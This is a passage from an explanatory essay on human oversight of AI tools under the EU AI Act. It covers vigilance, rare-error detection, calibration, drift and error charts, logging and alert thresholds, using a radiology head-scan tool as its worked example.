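In Mackworth's studies, a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline in detection. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, which suggests that a provider can't deal with automation bias by printing a warning in the manual.

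Researchers still disagree about what changes in the observer. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this work, describes three possibilities. The observer may become less able to tell a signal from a non-signal (a fall in d′). She may raise her threshold and report only the signals she is sure of. Or she may daydream or look elsewhere for a while and respond to nothing.

Opinion has shifted back and forth between the first two explanations, a stricter threshold for reporting signals and a loss of sensitivity. A 1977 survey by John Swets, who helped develop signal detection theory, found that a stricter threshold almost always explained at least part of the decline and often all of it. A 1995 meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions found a loss of sensitivity in the vast majority. Critics replied in 2016 that this loss could be an artefact of how sensitivity is calculated,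 because many vigilance tasks are so easy that people make almost no false alarms to begin with. If an observer's threshold then rises, her hits fall but her false alarms can hardly fall any further, so the calculated sensitivity (d′) drops even though she can tell signals from noise as well as before.

More recent analyses give more weight to the third possibility, lapses of attention. One study from 2021 found evidence of all three changes. Another team applied that study's method to a large existing data set and found lapses of attention where the data had seemed to show a loss of sensitivity. *The vigilance decrement* concludes that several causes often operate at once, which seems the safest reading. The dispute matters for design because a clearer signal helps an observer who can't tell signals apart but does little for one whose attention has lapsed.

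The double step in Mackworth's clock test was over in a moment, but by 1971 the psychologist Donald Broadbent had concluded that detections do not decline over time when signals persist. The vigilance decrement is therefore a bigger worry for someone who watches a live feed, such as one from a fleet of self-driving vehicles, than for a radiologist who works through head scans at her own pace, because each scan stays on the screen until she moves on.

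### People overlook rare errors

The second cause is the rarity of what people are looking for, and it affects the radiologist even though she works at her own pace. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for a target, such as a tool, among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. The picture stayed in view, but people missed the target far more often when it seldom appeared. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. When targets appear in 10% of images or fewer, untrained observers can miss 40% or more of them, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

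The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a larger and more lifelike example, a baggage-screening game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. Thirty of these each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found these very rare items 27% of the time, against 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Part of the gap may be because players had little chance to learn what the rarest items looked like, but an overseer also has little chance to learn what her tool's rarest errors look like. She may come to recognise the calcifications that it often mislabels as blood and still miss an error it makes once in a thousand scans.

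Expertise does not remove the effect. Trained radiologists and American airport screeners both show it, as *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes.

Rarity appears to change how people search. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, explains that it typically lowers both hits and false alarms. This suggests that people demand stronger evidence before they report a target and give up sooner when they see none. Some misses happen because people have answered "nothing there" so often that they press the button too fast, and they can catch these mistakes if they get a chance to correct them. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute the misses mainly to drifting attention. They had 60 members of the public search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50%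 of trials, and tracked how often participants' minds wandered. If they are right, the low-prevalence effect and the vigilance decrement have more in common than their separate literatures suggest.

The effect is also hard to eliminate. Wolfe and other researchers tried several remedies, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having them search in pairs. The only one that increased the detection of rare targets was bursts of trials in which targets were common and people received feedback, and it also increased false alarms. Forcing slower responses didn't help, which suggests that haste is not the whole explanation. Working in pairs didn't help either, so simply adding a second reader in hospitals may not be enough. But because the pairs worked together, the experiment doesn't settle the value of the separate checks that Article 14(5) requires for biometric matches.

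These experiments used ordinary visual searches, so applying their results to AI errors requires extrapolation. The overseer is looking for a mismatch between an output and a scan, and seeing the tool's answer may bias her towards it. But the head-scan tool in the earlier example is wrong on 5% of scans, which is well within the range where people searching for ordinary objects start to miss a great many of them.

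### People check a steady machine less

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested how well people monitor automation while doing other work. Forty people operated a flight simulation in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

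After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people whose routine varied in reliability. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and changes in reliability made no difference. This suggests that the participants who missed failures could have seen them but were attending to steering and fuel instead.

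This experiment shows most directly that people check a machine less when its behaviour gives them no reason to revise their opinion of it. People often cite it as proof that a highly reliable machine makes its overseers careless, but it mainly compared constant with changing reliability, and one of the constant routines performed poorly. The failures were problems the routine had not flagged, so the experiment concerns problems that people overlook when the machine gives no warning, and it reveals little about whether they follow wrong outputs.

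"Complacency", the usual name for this reduced checking, implies that the person is at fault, which may be unfair. Checking a good machine takes time from other work, and deferring to it can be the right policy. In an example from In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an AI tool diagnoses 90% of patients correctly and doctors diagnose 80%. If there are only two possible diagnoses and the tool and the doctor make mistakes independently, only the doctor will be right in 8% of cases (0.8 × 0.1) and only the tool in 18% (0.9 × 0.2). The tool is therefore right in about 69% of disagreements. A doctor who always defers to it will make fewer mistakes than one who always insists on her own diagnosis, but she will not correct any of its errors. To be useful as an overseer, she needs some way of telling in which disagreements the tool is wrong.

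According to In-Mind, which draws on a 2025 paper by Tobias Rieger and colleagues about highly reliable decision aids, people and AI together rarely do better than the AI alone, and human involvement tends to make AI-based decisions less accurate. The overseer in the earlier example would make decisions less accurate if each of her objections reversed the tool's reading, because she raises more false alarms than she catches errors. A hospital might still accept her false alarms if they only led to a second look and the errors she caught were dangerous.

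Evidence from partly automated cars, which the driver has to supervise, is less consistent. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier findings as mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often when the system was on. Some found that it left drivers with an unsuitable level of mental workload, while others found workload similar to manual driving. Glances and workload are also only indirect measures of detection, because a driver can look at the road and still miss an error by the system.

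### People lose the skill and the overview

The fourth cause develops more slowly. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then ask those same people to monitor the automation. People must also take over when it fails, which tends to happen in the most difficult situations.

Bainbridge's argument has two parts. First, people retain a skill by using it, and someone who only monitors gets little practice. The first overseers of an automated plant can draw on years of manual work, but their successors will never have done that work. Second, overseers can lack what researchers call situation awareness, an understanding of what is currently happening. A person who runs a process by hand knows its state because she has just been acting on it, while someone who has only been watching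 must first work it out, often with little time. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the greatest investment in training.

A radiologist who spends five years confirming a tool's marks may get quicker at confirming them but worse at finding a bleed on an unmarked scan. Her domain expertise would then weaken even as her system experience grew.

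Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined 18 experiments to see how the degree of automation affects people's performance, workload and situation awareness. The degree rises when a machine does more of the work within a stage of a task, or takes on later stages, which run from gathering and analysing information to choosing and carrying out an action. More automation improved performance and reduced workload while the machine worked, but it tended to weaken situation awareness and people's performance when the machine failed. The harm was most likely once automation moved from supporting analysis to supporting the choice of action. This suggests that a tool that highlights suspicious areas on a scan is less likely to cause this harm than one that recommends whether to send the patient to surgery.

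Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such results can predict how people will perform in complex workplaces. They argue that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, not just in degree, and that researchers should develop design principles by observing real settings. Their objection makes the meta-analysis a weaker basis for forecasting a particular hospital's hit rate. Short experiments are also better suited to studying how people lose track of what a system is doing than how they lose skill, which may take months or years to fade. Providers can still reasonably plan for the general trade-off between routine performance and recovery from failure.

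### When a better system still leaves fewer errors

Three of the four causes get worse as an AI system improves. Its errors become rarer, its steady performance gives people less reason to check, and they get less practice at correcting it. An upgrade can therefore lower the overseer's hit rate. What matters to patients, however, is the number of errors that nobody catches:

uncaught errors = N × p × (1 − H)

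Here N is the number of outputs, p is the error prevalence (the share of outputs that are wrong) and H is the hit rate. Suppose an upgrade reduces prevalence from p₁ to p₂ and the number of outputs stays the same. The number of uncaught errors falls as long as the new hit rate, H₂, satisfies:

H₂ > 1 − (p₁ / p₂) × (1 − H₁)

In the running example, the tool gets 50 of 1,000 scans wrong and the overseer catches 30 of those errors, leaving 20 uncaught. If an upgrade halves the errors to 25, the right-hand side is 1 − 2 × 0.4, or 0.2. Patients are then better off if she still catches more than 20% of the errors, which means at least six. If the upgrade leaves fewer than 20 errors, they are better off even if she catches none. A better overseer has to keep catching a larger share of the errors for patients to benefit. One who used to catch 90% would have to catch more than 80% after the same upgrade.

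Signal detection theory can estimate how far the hit rate would fall if the overseer adapted sensibly. The upgrade makes errors rarer, raising the odds that a reading is correct from 19:1 to 39:1, so she should require evidence about twice as strong before she objects. If her d′ stays at 1.5 and she gives misses and false alarms the same relative weight as before, her criterion, c, rises from about 0.5 to 1.0, and her hit rate falls from 60% to about 41%. She then misses about 15 errors instead of 20 and raises about 39 false alarms instead of 95, although the hit rate alone would make oversight look worse.

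Other outcomes are worse. All the numbers in the table below are invented. The last row assumes that 25 of the original 50 errors were obvious and 25 were subtle, and that she caught 24 of the obvious ones and six of the subtle ones.

| Situation | Errors by the tool | Caught | Uncaught | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the upgrade | 50 | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| After it, the overseer sensibly raises her threshold | 25 | about 10 | about 15 | about 41% |
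| After it, she almost stops checking | 25 | 2 | 23 | 8% |
| The upgrade removes only the obvious errors, and she checks as before | 25 | 6 | 19 | 24% |

In the last row, her behaviour hasn't changed. Her hit rate falls from 60% to 24% only because the errors she was good at catching have gone. Halving the tool's errors therefore reduces the number she misses only from 20 to 19. If she also became slightly less careful and caught four of the subtle errors instead of six, she would miss 21.

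The calculation also assumes that the hospital uses the tool on the same number of scans. If it responded to the upgrade by doubling that number to 2,000, the sensible overseer would leave about 29 errors uncaught each month, more than before, although each patient's risk would be lower.

### What an interface can change

Interface design can help most when signals are brief or faint. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people detect stronger signals more reliably and keep doing so for longer, and that longer signals are also easier to detect, up to about four seconds. A notice that scans have stopped reaching the server should therefore stand out and stay on the screen until someone deals with it. Such a notice also helps with omissions, because the overseer would otherwise have nothing to see. Alerts can make other problems visible too, though people learn to ignore alerts that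 are often wrong.

People detect fewer problems the longer they watch, and changing the display does not shorten their shift. In a 1958 experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced this decline, but an employer could copy that only by planning breaks or rotating staff. Interface design also can do little about how rare errors are. The interface can include planted errors to make them less rare, but someone has to allow the overseer time to deal with them.

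People check less mainly because of their workload. Parasuraman and colleagues found that the drop in checking disappeared when monitoring was the only task, so a hospital might benefit more from giving radiologists protected time to review an AI tool's output than from redesigning the screen. A good display makes each check quicker, but a department will lose that benefit if it uses the time saved to assign more scans.

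Radiologists need to read some scans without the tool to keep their skills, although this gives up part of the time the tool was bought to save. Showing the original scan beside the tool's conclusion can help them keep track of the case, but they won't practise searching if the answer is already there. A provider can recommend a share of unaided readings and a maximum number of scans per hour in its instructions for use, but only the hospital can hire enough radiologists to follow that advice.

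## Which signs of malfunction can a system show its overseer?

Radiologists can act only on the signs of malfunction that reach them, however much time their hospital gives them. Software can compute many such signs, some before the tool produces an output and others only months later, but each misses some errors.

| Sign | What the software computes | When it can arrive | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
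| Running check | Whether every eligible scan has produced an output | Within minutes | Wrong outputs |
| Input check | Whether image size, slice thickness and sharpness stay within set limits | Before the output | Errors on good images |
| Unfamiliarity score | How far a scan lies from typical ones | With the output | Errors on ordinary-looking scans |
| Confidence score | The tool's own estimate that it is right | With the output | Errors with high scores |
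| Second model | Whether other models give the same answer | With the output | Errors that the models share |
| Drift statistic | How far recent inputs or outputs differ from a reference period | After days to months | Faults that were always there, and small shifts |
| Error rate, overall or by group | The share of checked outputs that were wrong | After weeks to months | Errors nobody confirms, and small increases |

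aai-institute's *Human Oversight*, an engineering guide to the AI Act, links automated tracking of drift and performance to Article 14(4)(a). It adds that software can automate little of oversight beyond collecting such figures. People still have to interpret them and decide what to do.

### Is the system running?

A worklist without flags can hide a complete failure, so the simplest check is to count outputs. The Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, counts the outputs of its 17 in-house imaging algorithms every week (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026, *State of the AI*). The count for a program that traces nerve fibres in the brain once fell to zero because someone had changed the text description attached to the relevant scans, and the routing software no longer recognised them. Before the clinic began systematic monitoring in 2024, it often learned of missing results from the radiologists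 who were waiting for them.

A partial failure is harder to see. In *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool* (2025), 67 of 819 head scans (about 8%) taken after an injury had no AI report available. Patient numbers vary from week to week, so a weekly total of reports could easily hide a shortfall of that size. A better check matches each eligible scan to an output and shows the radiologist "not analysed" where there is none, so that she can't mistake a missing result for a clear one.

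### Input quality and unfamiliar cases

An input check compares a scan's properties with limits that the provider or hospital has set. After the Mayo Clinic installed a new type of CT scanner, a program that outlines arteries in the head and neck often crashed on the new scans. When specialists had to work without the program, their median time to prepare a case rose from 19 minutes to 44. The crashes seemed unrelated until an annual review traced most of them to very large images and very thin slices. The clinic no longer sends the program images above 512 × 512 pixels or with slices under half a millimetre. Its software also sends an alert when a new scanner model appears or a measurement falls outside the range seen before.

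However, most wrong readings may come from good images. *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* (2026) lists 101 scans on which a tool reported bleeding that wasn't there. Only 16 involved image artefacts. The rest included 35 with thickened membranes around the brain, 16 with dense masses and 10 with calcifications. An input check would probably have passed nearly all of these, because the scanner had recorded the patient's anatomy correctly.

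An unfamiliarity score measures how unusual a whole image is. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) tested one on 898 chest X-rays from a British hospital trust. A separate image model turned each X-ray into a long list of numbers, which software condensed to 27. The score, called Hotelling's T², measures how far an X-ray lies from the average on those 27 numbers, allowing for how much they normally vary. It flagged 78 X-rays, and the team report that 90% of these had quality problems, such as poor positioning, artefacts or implants in view.

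That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the team derived their threshold from the 90th percentile of the scores, so it would flag a little under a tenth of the images in almost any collection. They also didn't test whether the AI tools made more mistakes on the flagged X-rays. Some team members work for the company that makes the monitoring platform. A score like this could well warn a radiologist that a scan shows a brain after surgery, but it would be little help with a common calcification that looks like blood.

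### Confidence scores and calibration

A confidence score is the system's own estimate of how likely its output is to be right. It is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that outputs with a score of 90% are right about 90% of the time. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). An analyst sorts the outputs into M groups by confidence and compares each group's accuracy with its average score:

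ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|, summed over groups m = 1 to M

Here nₘ is the number of outputs in group m, N is the total, accₘ is the share of the group that was right and confₘ is its average confidence. Suppose the head-scan tool's 1,000 readings, 50 of them wrong, fall into three groups:

| Scans | Average confidence | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 99% | 784 (98%) | 16 |
| 150 | 90% | 132 (88%) | 18 |
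| 50 | 70% | 34 (68%) | 16 |

The ECE is 0.80 × 0.01 + 0.15 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.012, so the scores are wrong by about 1.2 percentage points on average, which is very good. A radiologist who rechecked only the 50 least confident readings would find 16 errors with little effort. But another 16 errors, almost a third of the total, have scores of about 99%, and she would have to search 800 scans to find them.

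A low ECE doesn't guarantee a useful score either. If the tool gave every scan a confidence of 95%, its ECE would be zero, because it is right 95% of the time, but the radiologist couldn't use the score to decide which scans to recheck. A provider should therefore also report how well the score separates right outputs from wrong ones. Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues (2026) examined this kind of practical use in *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm*, with a tool's confidence score as a threshold on 2,960 head scans.

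The overseer sees a confidence score with the output but no evidence of its calibration, because calculating the expected calibration error (ECE) requires confirmed answers. Calibration can also deteriorate when the patients or scanners change, as *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (2026) points out. The calibration figure in the provider's manual may then no longer hold at the hospital. Whether a displayed score helps people catch errors also depends on how they respond to it.

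### Disagreement with a second model

Another way to find doubtful outputs is to run the same scan through other models. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, trained five models to look for bleeding and compared their answers with a commercial tool's on 2,919 head scans. The method doesn't need access to the tool's internal workings, so a hospital could in principle use it on a product it has bought.

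| | At least one model disagreed | All five models agreed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial tool wrong | 454 | 138 | 592 |
| Commercial tool right | 848 | 1,479 | 2,327 |

If any disagreement counts as an objection, the five models have a hit rate of 77%, a false-alarm rate of 36% and a modest d′ of about 1.1. Most of the 138 errors that all five models made involved very faint bleeds or features that closely resembled blood.

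When Fang and colleagues used stricter thresholds to decide which scans should lower a radiologist's confidence, the benefit depended on the tool's answer. They estimated the gain in accuracy assuming that 5% of scans contain a bleed and that radiologists correct the errors among flagged scans. For scans the tool had marked as bleeding, accuracy would improve by 38% in relative terms, with false alarms on 0.14% of cases. For scans it had marked as clear, accuracy would improve by only 0.41%, with false alarms on 1.4%. A second model would therefore help least with bleeds the tool missed, which are also the errors radiologists are least likely to find on their own.

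An independent measurement, such as a follow-up scan or a surgeon's findings, doesn't depend on the models' training, so it can expose errors the models have in common. It usually comes too late to protect the same patient, and many patients never get one.

### Why confident errors pass several checks at once

Suppose the tool marks a calcification as a bleed with 99% confidence. The image is sharp, so it passes the input check. Calcifications are common, so the unfamiliarity score is low. Other models trained on similar scans may well make the same mistake, and the running check records a completed analysis. Most of these checks measure, directly or indirectly, whether a scan resembles a model's training scans. The tool made this error because the scan resembles earlier scans of real bleeds.

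Adding checks therefore protects less than their separate hit rates suggest. If three checks each missed 20% of errors for unrelated reasons, only 0.8% of errors would escape all three. If they all missed the same errors, 20% would escape. To be candid about this, a provider should report how many known errors escaped every check. To catch those errors, the deployer depends on the overseer's domain expertise or on evidence from outside the system.

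### Drift statistics

Drift is invisible in a single case, so software has to compare groups of cases. A common measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which Cook and colleagues use alongside other tests:

D = the largest value of |F₁(x) − F₂(x)| over all x

F₁(x) is the share of cases in a reference period with a value of x or less, and F₂(x) is the same share for recent cases. The value could be a patient's age, the brightness of an image or the tool's confidence score. If 40% of patients were 60 or younger last year and 50% are this month, and the gap is no wider at any other age, then D, the largest gap between F₁ and F₂, is 0.10.

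Whether that gap counts as a signal depends on the number of scans. Under the usual approximation, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, D has to exceed about 1.36 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two samples. With 1,000 reference scans and 1,000 recent ones, the limit is about 0.06, so the hospital would notice the change, but with only 100 recent scans the limit rises to about 0.14 and the hospital would miss it.

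Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) tested three methods for detecting changes in a model's inputs, using artificial changes and the arrival of COVID-19 in chest X-rays (*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*). Detection depended heavily on sample size and patient features. They also found that a model's performance was a poor guide to whether its inputs had changed.

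A change in a tool's inputs doesn't necessarily make the tool worse. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* distinguishes changes that a statistical test can detect, changes that affect information the model uses, and changes that worsen a particular measure of performance. A new scanner might alter the background of every image in a way the model ignores, triggering an alarm even though the model performs as well as before. A problem can also develop in one group of patients while the model's outputs stay almost stable. A drift alarm is therefore best treated as a reason to check some cases, and the absence of one is only weak evidence that the tool is working well.

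Software can also monitor a tool's outputs. Luis and colleagues used a cumulative sum chart, which keeps a running total of the evidence that a tool has begun to report a finding too often or too rarely, given the patients' age and sex. Small deviations add up in the total, and nobody has to confirm the correct answers. In their study, most findings stayed stable. The charts signalled a change in four, but some of these signals may be due to chance because the team ran many charts without correcting for their number. The method can also miss errors that offset each other. If a tool starts to miss ten more bleeds a month and to report bleeds in ten more healthy scans, the share of positive outputs doesn't change.

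### Charting confirmed errors

The most direct sign of decline is a rise in the error rate itself. A control chart, which hospitals have borrowed from manufacturing, plots the rate each month against limits that chance alone would rarely cross. Chow, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, describe proposals to use such limits for AI tools. The conventional upper limit lies three standard deviations above the normal rate:

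upper limit = p + 3 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the normal error rate and n is the number of checked scans. For the head-scan tool p is 5%. With 1,000 checked scans a month the limit is about 7.1%, and with 100 it is about 11.5%. The consequences for a small hospital are serious:

| | 1,000 checked scans a month | 100 checked scans a month |
|---|---|---|
| Errors needed to cross the limit | 71 | 12 |
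| Chance of a signal in one month if the error rate rises to 8% | About 87% | About 10% |
| Chance of a signal in one month if it doubles to 10% | Over 99% | About 30% |

If the error rate doubles, the small hospital will miss the change in seven months out of ten. It will wait more than three months for a signal on average, and about a third of the time it will still have no signal after three months.

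Combining three months of data would lower its limit to about 8.8% and raise the chance of noticing a doubling to roughly 75%, but only after the fault had lasted the whole quarter. Long averages can also hide a rise. At the Mayo Clinic, the monthly share of crashes in the artery program rose through much of 2024 while its running average stayed below 5%. Pooling results from ten small hospitals would help detect a faulty software update that affects all of them. But if only one hospital had changed its scanner, a doubling there would raise the pooled rate only from 5% to 5.5%.

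### Where confirmed errors come from

A chart of errors requires the right answer for every scan in it. The radiologist's report is usually the quickest source, but reports contain errors too. *AI-assisted hemorrhage detection following endovascular stroke treatment* (2026) examined 495 scans, of which 197 showed bleeding. Routine reports missed 16 of those, and the AI tool missed 8. A hospital that treated the reports as the right answers would have counted some of the tool's correct answers as errors.

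Reports are also less independent if radiologists see the tool's answer first. At one of the two hospital trusts that Luis and colleagues studied, the modelled chance that a reader accepted the AI output rose from about 70% at the start to just over 80% after ten sessions. The readers may have learned when to trust the tool, or they may have checked less, and without confirmed answers the team couldn't tell which. No individual reader's change crossed the study's control limits. The ambiguity still matters for hospitals that measure error by counting overrides, because the tool will appear to improve if tired readers stop objecting.

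A better source is a random sample of scans that radiologists read without seeing the AI's output. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests a similar check for tools that clear X-rays on their own, in which radiologists would report a random selection of those the AI called normal. The sample has to include unflagged cases, or it won't reveal missed bleeds. Language models can reduce the clerical work by extracting diagnoses from existing reports, though they will carry over any mistakes in those reports. Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues, in *Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT*, assessed one such model as a monitor, using 332,809 American head scans from December 2023 to May 2024.

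Each source adds a delay. A blind second reading might take days, while follow-up scans and surgery can take weeks or months. If a scanner changes on 1 March and the hospital confirms errors from follow-up scans within four weeks, the chart for March will not be complete until the end of April. A small hospital could then need several more months to see a signal.

### Error rates by group

An overall error rate can hide a fault that affects few people. If 80 of the 1,000 monthly scans are of children and the tool's error rate for them doubles from 5% to 10%, the hospital will see about 54 errors instead of 50, far below the 71 needed to cross the limit. A separate chart for children would have a limit of about 12.3%, which ten errors would cross, and would signal the doubling in only about one month out of four.

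Monitoring by group therefore takes longer or requires extra sampling. Luis and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 383 X-rays for each category of patient or image they wanted to represent. The hospital in the example would take nearly five months to scan that many children. Charting more groups also produces more false alarms. If each chart gives a false alarm in 0.4% of months, 20 unrelated charts will produce at least one in about 8% of months.

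The choice of groups also matters, because a haemorrhage tool might do equally well for men and women but miss most thin bleeds along the skull. Chavoshi, Mansuri and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Performance Evaluation of a Commercial Deep Learning Model*, set out to evaluate such a tool by the type and location of the bleed as well as by demographic group. A deployer also can't chart results for a group it doesn't record. For example, an employer that never asks applicants for their first language has no direct way to see that its interview program underrates people who speak English as a second language.

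### What the logs must record

When someone discovers a missed bleed weeks later, the hospital needs to find out what happened. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by both the provider and the deployer. Two draft standards give the details: prEN 18229-1, the European draft on logging, and ISO/IEC 24970, the international draft it builds on. Neither was final in June 2026, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026).

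The European draft defines an event broadly enough to include an expected change that doesn't occur. This helps with detection because a scan that never reached the tool would otherwise leave no trace. The draft treats traceability more narrowly, calling for enough information for an authority or the provider to verify that the system was operating as the version sold and within its intended purpose. A tool can meet both conditions and still miss a bleed, so a log that satisfies this test may not help an overseer understand the failure. A separate clause covers events that help deployers monitor the system, and this clause should matter most to hospitals.

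In CEN's *Artificial intelligence*, the 2025 text of the international draft, a log entry can contain the time, the component or person that produced it, a code for the event type, the data themselves and a severity level. Errors, unusual inputs, drift and human intervention can trigger an entry. According to VDE's summary of the draft, logs must also show how the system handled an error, including any retries or fallbacks and whether it notified the user.

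To reconstruct the missed bleed, the hospital would need to link entries that answer these questions:

- When did the scan arrive, and from which scanner?
- Which version of the model analysed it?
- What did the input checks, output and confidence score show at the time?
- What appeared on the radiologist's screen, and when did she open it?
- Did she accept, change or override the output?

With those answers, the hospital could tell whether the warning was never available or appeared and the radiologist carried on. The log couldn't show whether she noticed the warning and misjudged it or never saw it. Only she could help answer that, and her memory of one scan among hundreds will be poor.

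Logs also have to last long enough to be analysed. Where harm could be irreversible, the European draft requires the provider to keep them until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. In the study by Luis and colleagues, the platform kept raw monitoring data for only 30 days, and the team extracted one trust's data too late to analyse its inputs or outputs for drift. Privacy is a reason to limit retention, however, and VDE notes that only logs needed for regulatory or legal purposes should go into long-term storage.

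### Language models and agents

A language model can state its confidence in words or as a percentage. The model generates that percentage as part of its text, so it may not match the model's accuracy. A provider has to test it like any other confidence score, by comparing it with the share of answers that prove right. Long answers make the score harder to test and interpret. If a model drafts a patient summary with 20 statements and reports 90% confidence, a doctor can't tell whether its confidence is slightly reduced for every statement or very low for two. A score for each statement would help her more, if someone has checked that these individual scores are calibrated.

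AI agents carry out tasks through a series of actions, such as searches, file changes and messages, so overseers need a record of those actions as well as of the final result. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that even a complete list of inputs, outputs and actions is not enough, because many serious failures come from confusion about who was responsible, what a person delegated and whether anyone exercised oversight. Suppose a recruiter asks an agent to shortlist people with "recent experience", and it drops everyone who has just returned from parental leave. Every search in the log worked as intended, but the agent applied the instruction badly. An overseer can find that fault only if the log also contains the instruction, the criteria the agent used and any approval by the recruiter. The example suggests the paper is right that a list of actions leaves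 out information overseers need, but the paper does not test whether people detect more failures when logs include it.

An agent that performs 600 actions in an hour leaves a log that would take 100 minutes to review at ten seconds an action, so most overseers will rely on a summary. If the agent writes the summary, the overseer may never notice an action that the summary omits or describes wrongly. The wording can also influence a reviewer without adding evidence, as it did with one of the language models in the restaurant experiment by Chen and colleagues. It therefore seems safer for separate software to build the summary from the log and link each line to the entries behind it. Rare but serious actions, such as deleting records or writing to an applicant, should have their own line, because a total of 600 completed actions would hide them.

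## When should a system alert its overseer?

An alert interrupts the overseer, whereas a log entry helps only if she reads it. Most signs of malfunction that software can compute, such as confidence scores and drift statistics, are numbers, so someone has to choose the value that triggers an alert. A lower threshold catches more errors but also interrupts the overseer for more correct outputs. Designers in safety-critical industries usually set it very low to miss as few critical events as possible, as *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains, and most of the resulting alarms are false.

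### How often an alert is right

The predictive value of an alert is the share of alerts that point to a real error. If p is the error prevalence, H the alert's hit rate and F its false-alarm rate, then:

predictive value = (p × H) / (p × H + (1 − p) × F)

Suppose the hospital adds an alert that flags the head-scan tool's readings when they are likely to be wrong. The table shows a month of 1,000 scans under three conditions.

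| | Looser setting, 5% of readings wrong | Looser setting, 1% wrong | Stricter setting, 5% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate and false-alarm rate | 80% and 10% | 80% and 10% | 50% and 2% |
| Errors flagged | 40 of 50 | 8 of 10 | 25 of 50 |
| Correct readings flagged | 95 | 99 | 19 |
| Total alerts | 135 | 107 | 44 |
| Predictive value | 30% | 7% | 57% |
| Errors left unflagged | 10 | 2 | 25 |

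The first two columns differ only in the tool's accuracy. A provider that raises this accuracy from 95% to 99% without changing the alert will therefore make each alert much less likely to be correct. With the stricter setting, more than half of the alerts are correct, but 25 errors go unflagged instead of 10. Both settings have a d′ of about 2.1, so they separate errors from correct readings about equally well. The choice between them depends on how harmful missed errors and false alarms are.

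Overseers will notice an alarm system's predictive value, the share of its alarms that are correct, more readily than its hit rate or false-alarm rate. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, argue that people can learn the predictive value roughly from experience, but not the other two rates.

### Setting the threshold

Signal detection theory gives a rule for the threshold that costs least on average. The system should alert when:

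L ≥ ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

L, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the reading were wrong than if it were right. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) assigns a value to each of the four possible outcomes. The cost of a miss is then the value of a hit minus the value of a miss, and the cost of a false alarm is the value of a correct silence minus the value of a false alarm.

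An equivalent version is easier to use. The system should alert when the probability of an error is at least:

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a missed error is 12 times as bad as an unnecessary check, the system should alert when the probability of an error is above 1/13, or about 8%. Most alerts near that cut-off will be false, but the hospital should still want them. A low predictive value therefore doesn't prove that the threshold is badly set.

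At 5% prevalence, the looser of the two settings in the table flags 15 more errors and 76 more correct readings than the stricter one, so it is better if a miss is more than about five times as harmful as a false alarm. At 1% prevalence, it flags three more errors and 79 more correct readings, so a miss would have to be more than 26 times as harmful. The threshold should therefore rise as the tool improves. It should also be lower for readings that the tool called clear, because a missed bleed is usually more dangerous than a harmless calcification that the tool marked.

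Few hospitals could quantify the harm of a missed bleed, so another method is to decide how many false alarms people can tolerate and then catch as many errors as possible within that limit. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) applies this method to a system that uses sound to warn drivers of hidden hazards. When false positives were limited to 1% of the short windows of sound it judged, the system still gave 58 false alarms per hour of hazard-free driving. A 5% limit gave 262. These figures are rough, because the hazard-free recordings lasted only about six minutes in total, but they show why a provider should state the limit in alarms per hour or per shift. Even a low percentage can mean frequent false alarms when a system makes hundreds of judgements an hour.

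### How people respond to alerts and to silence

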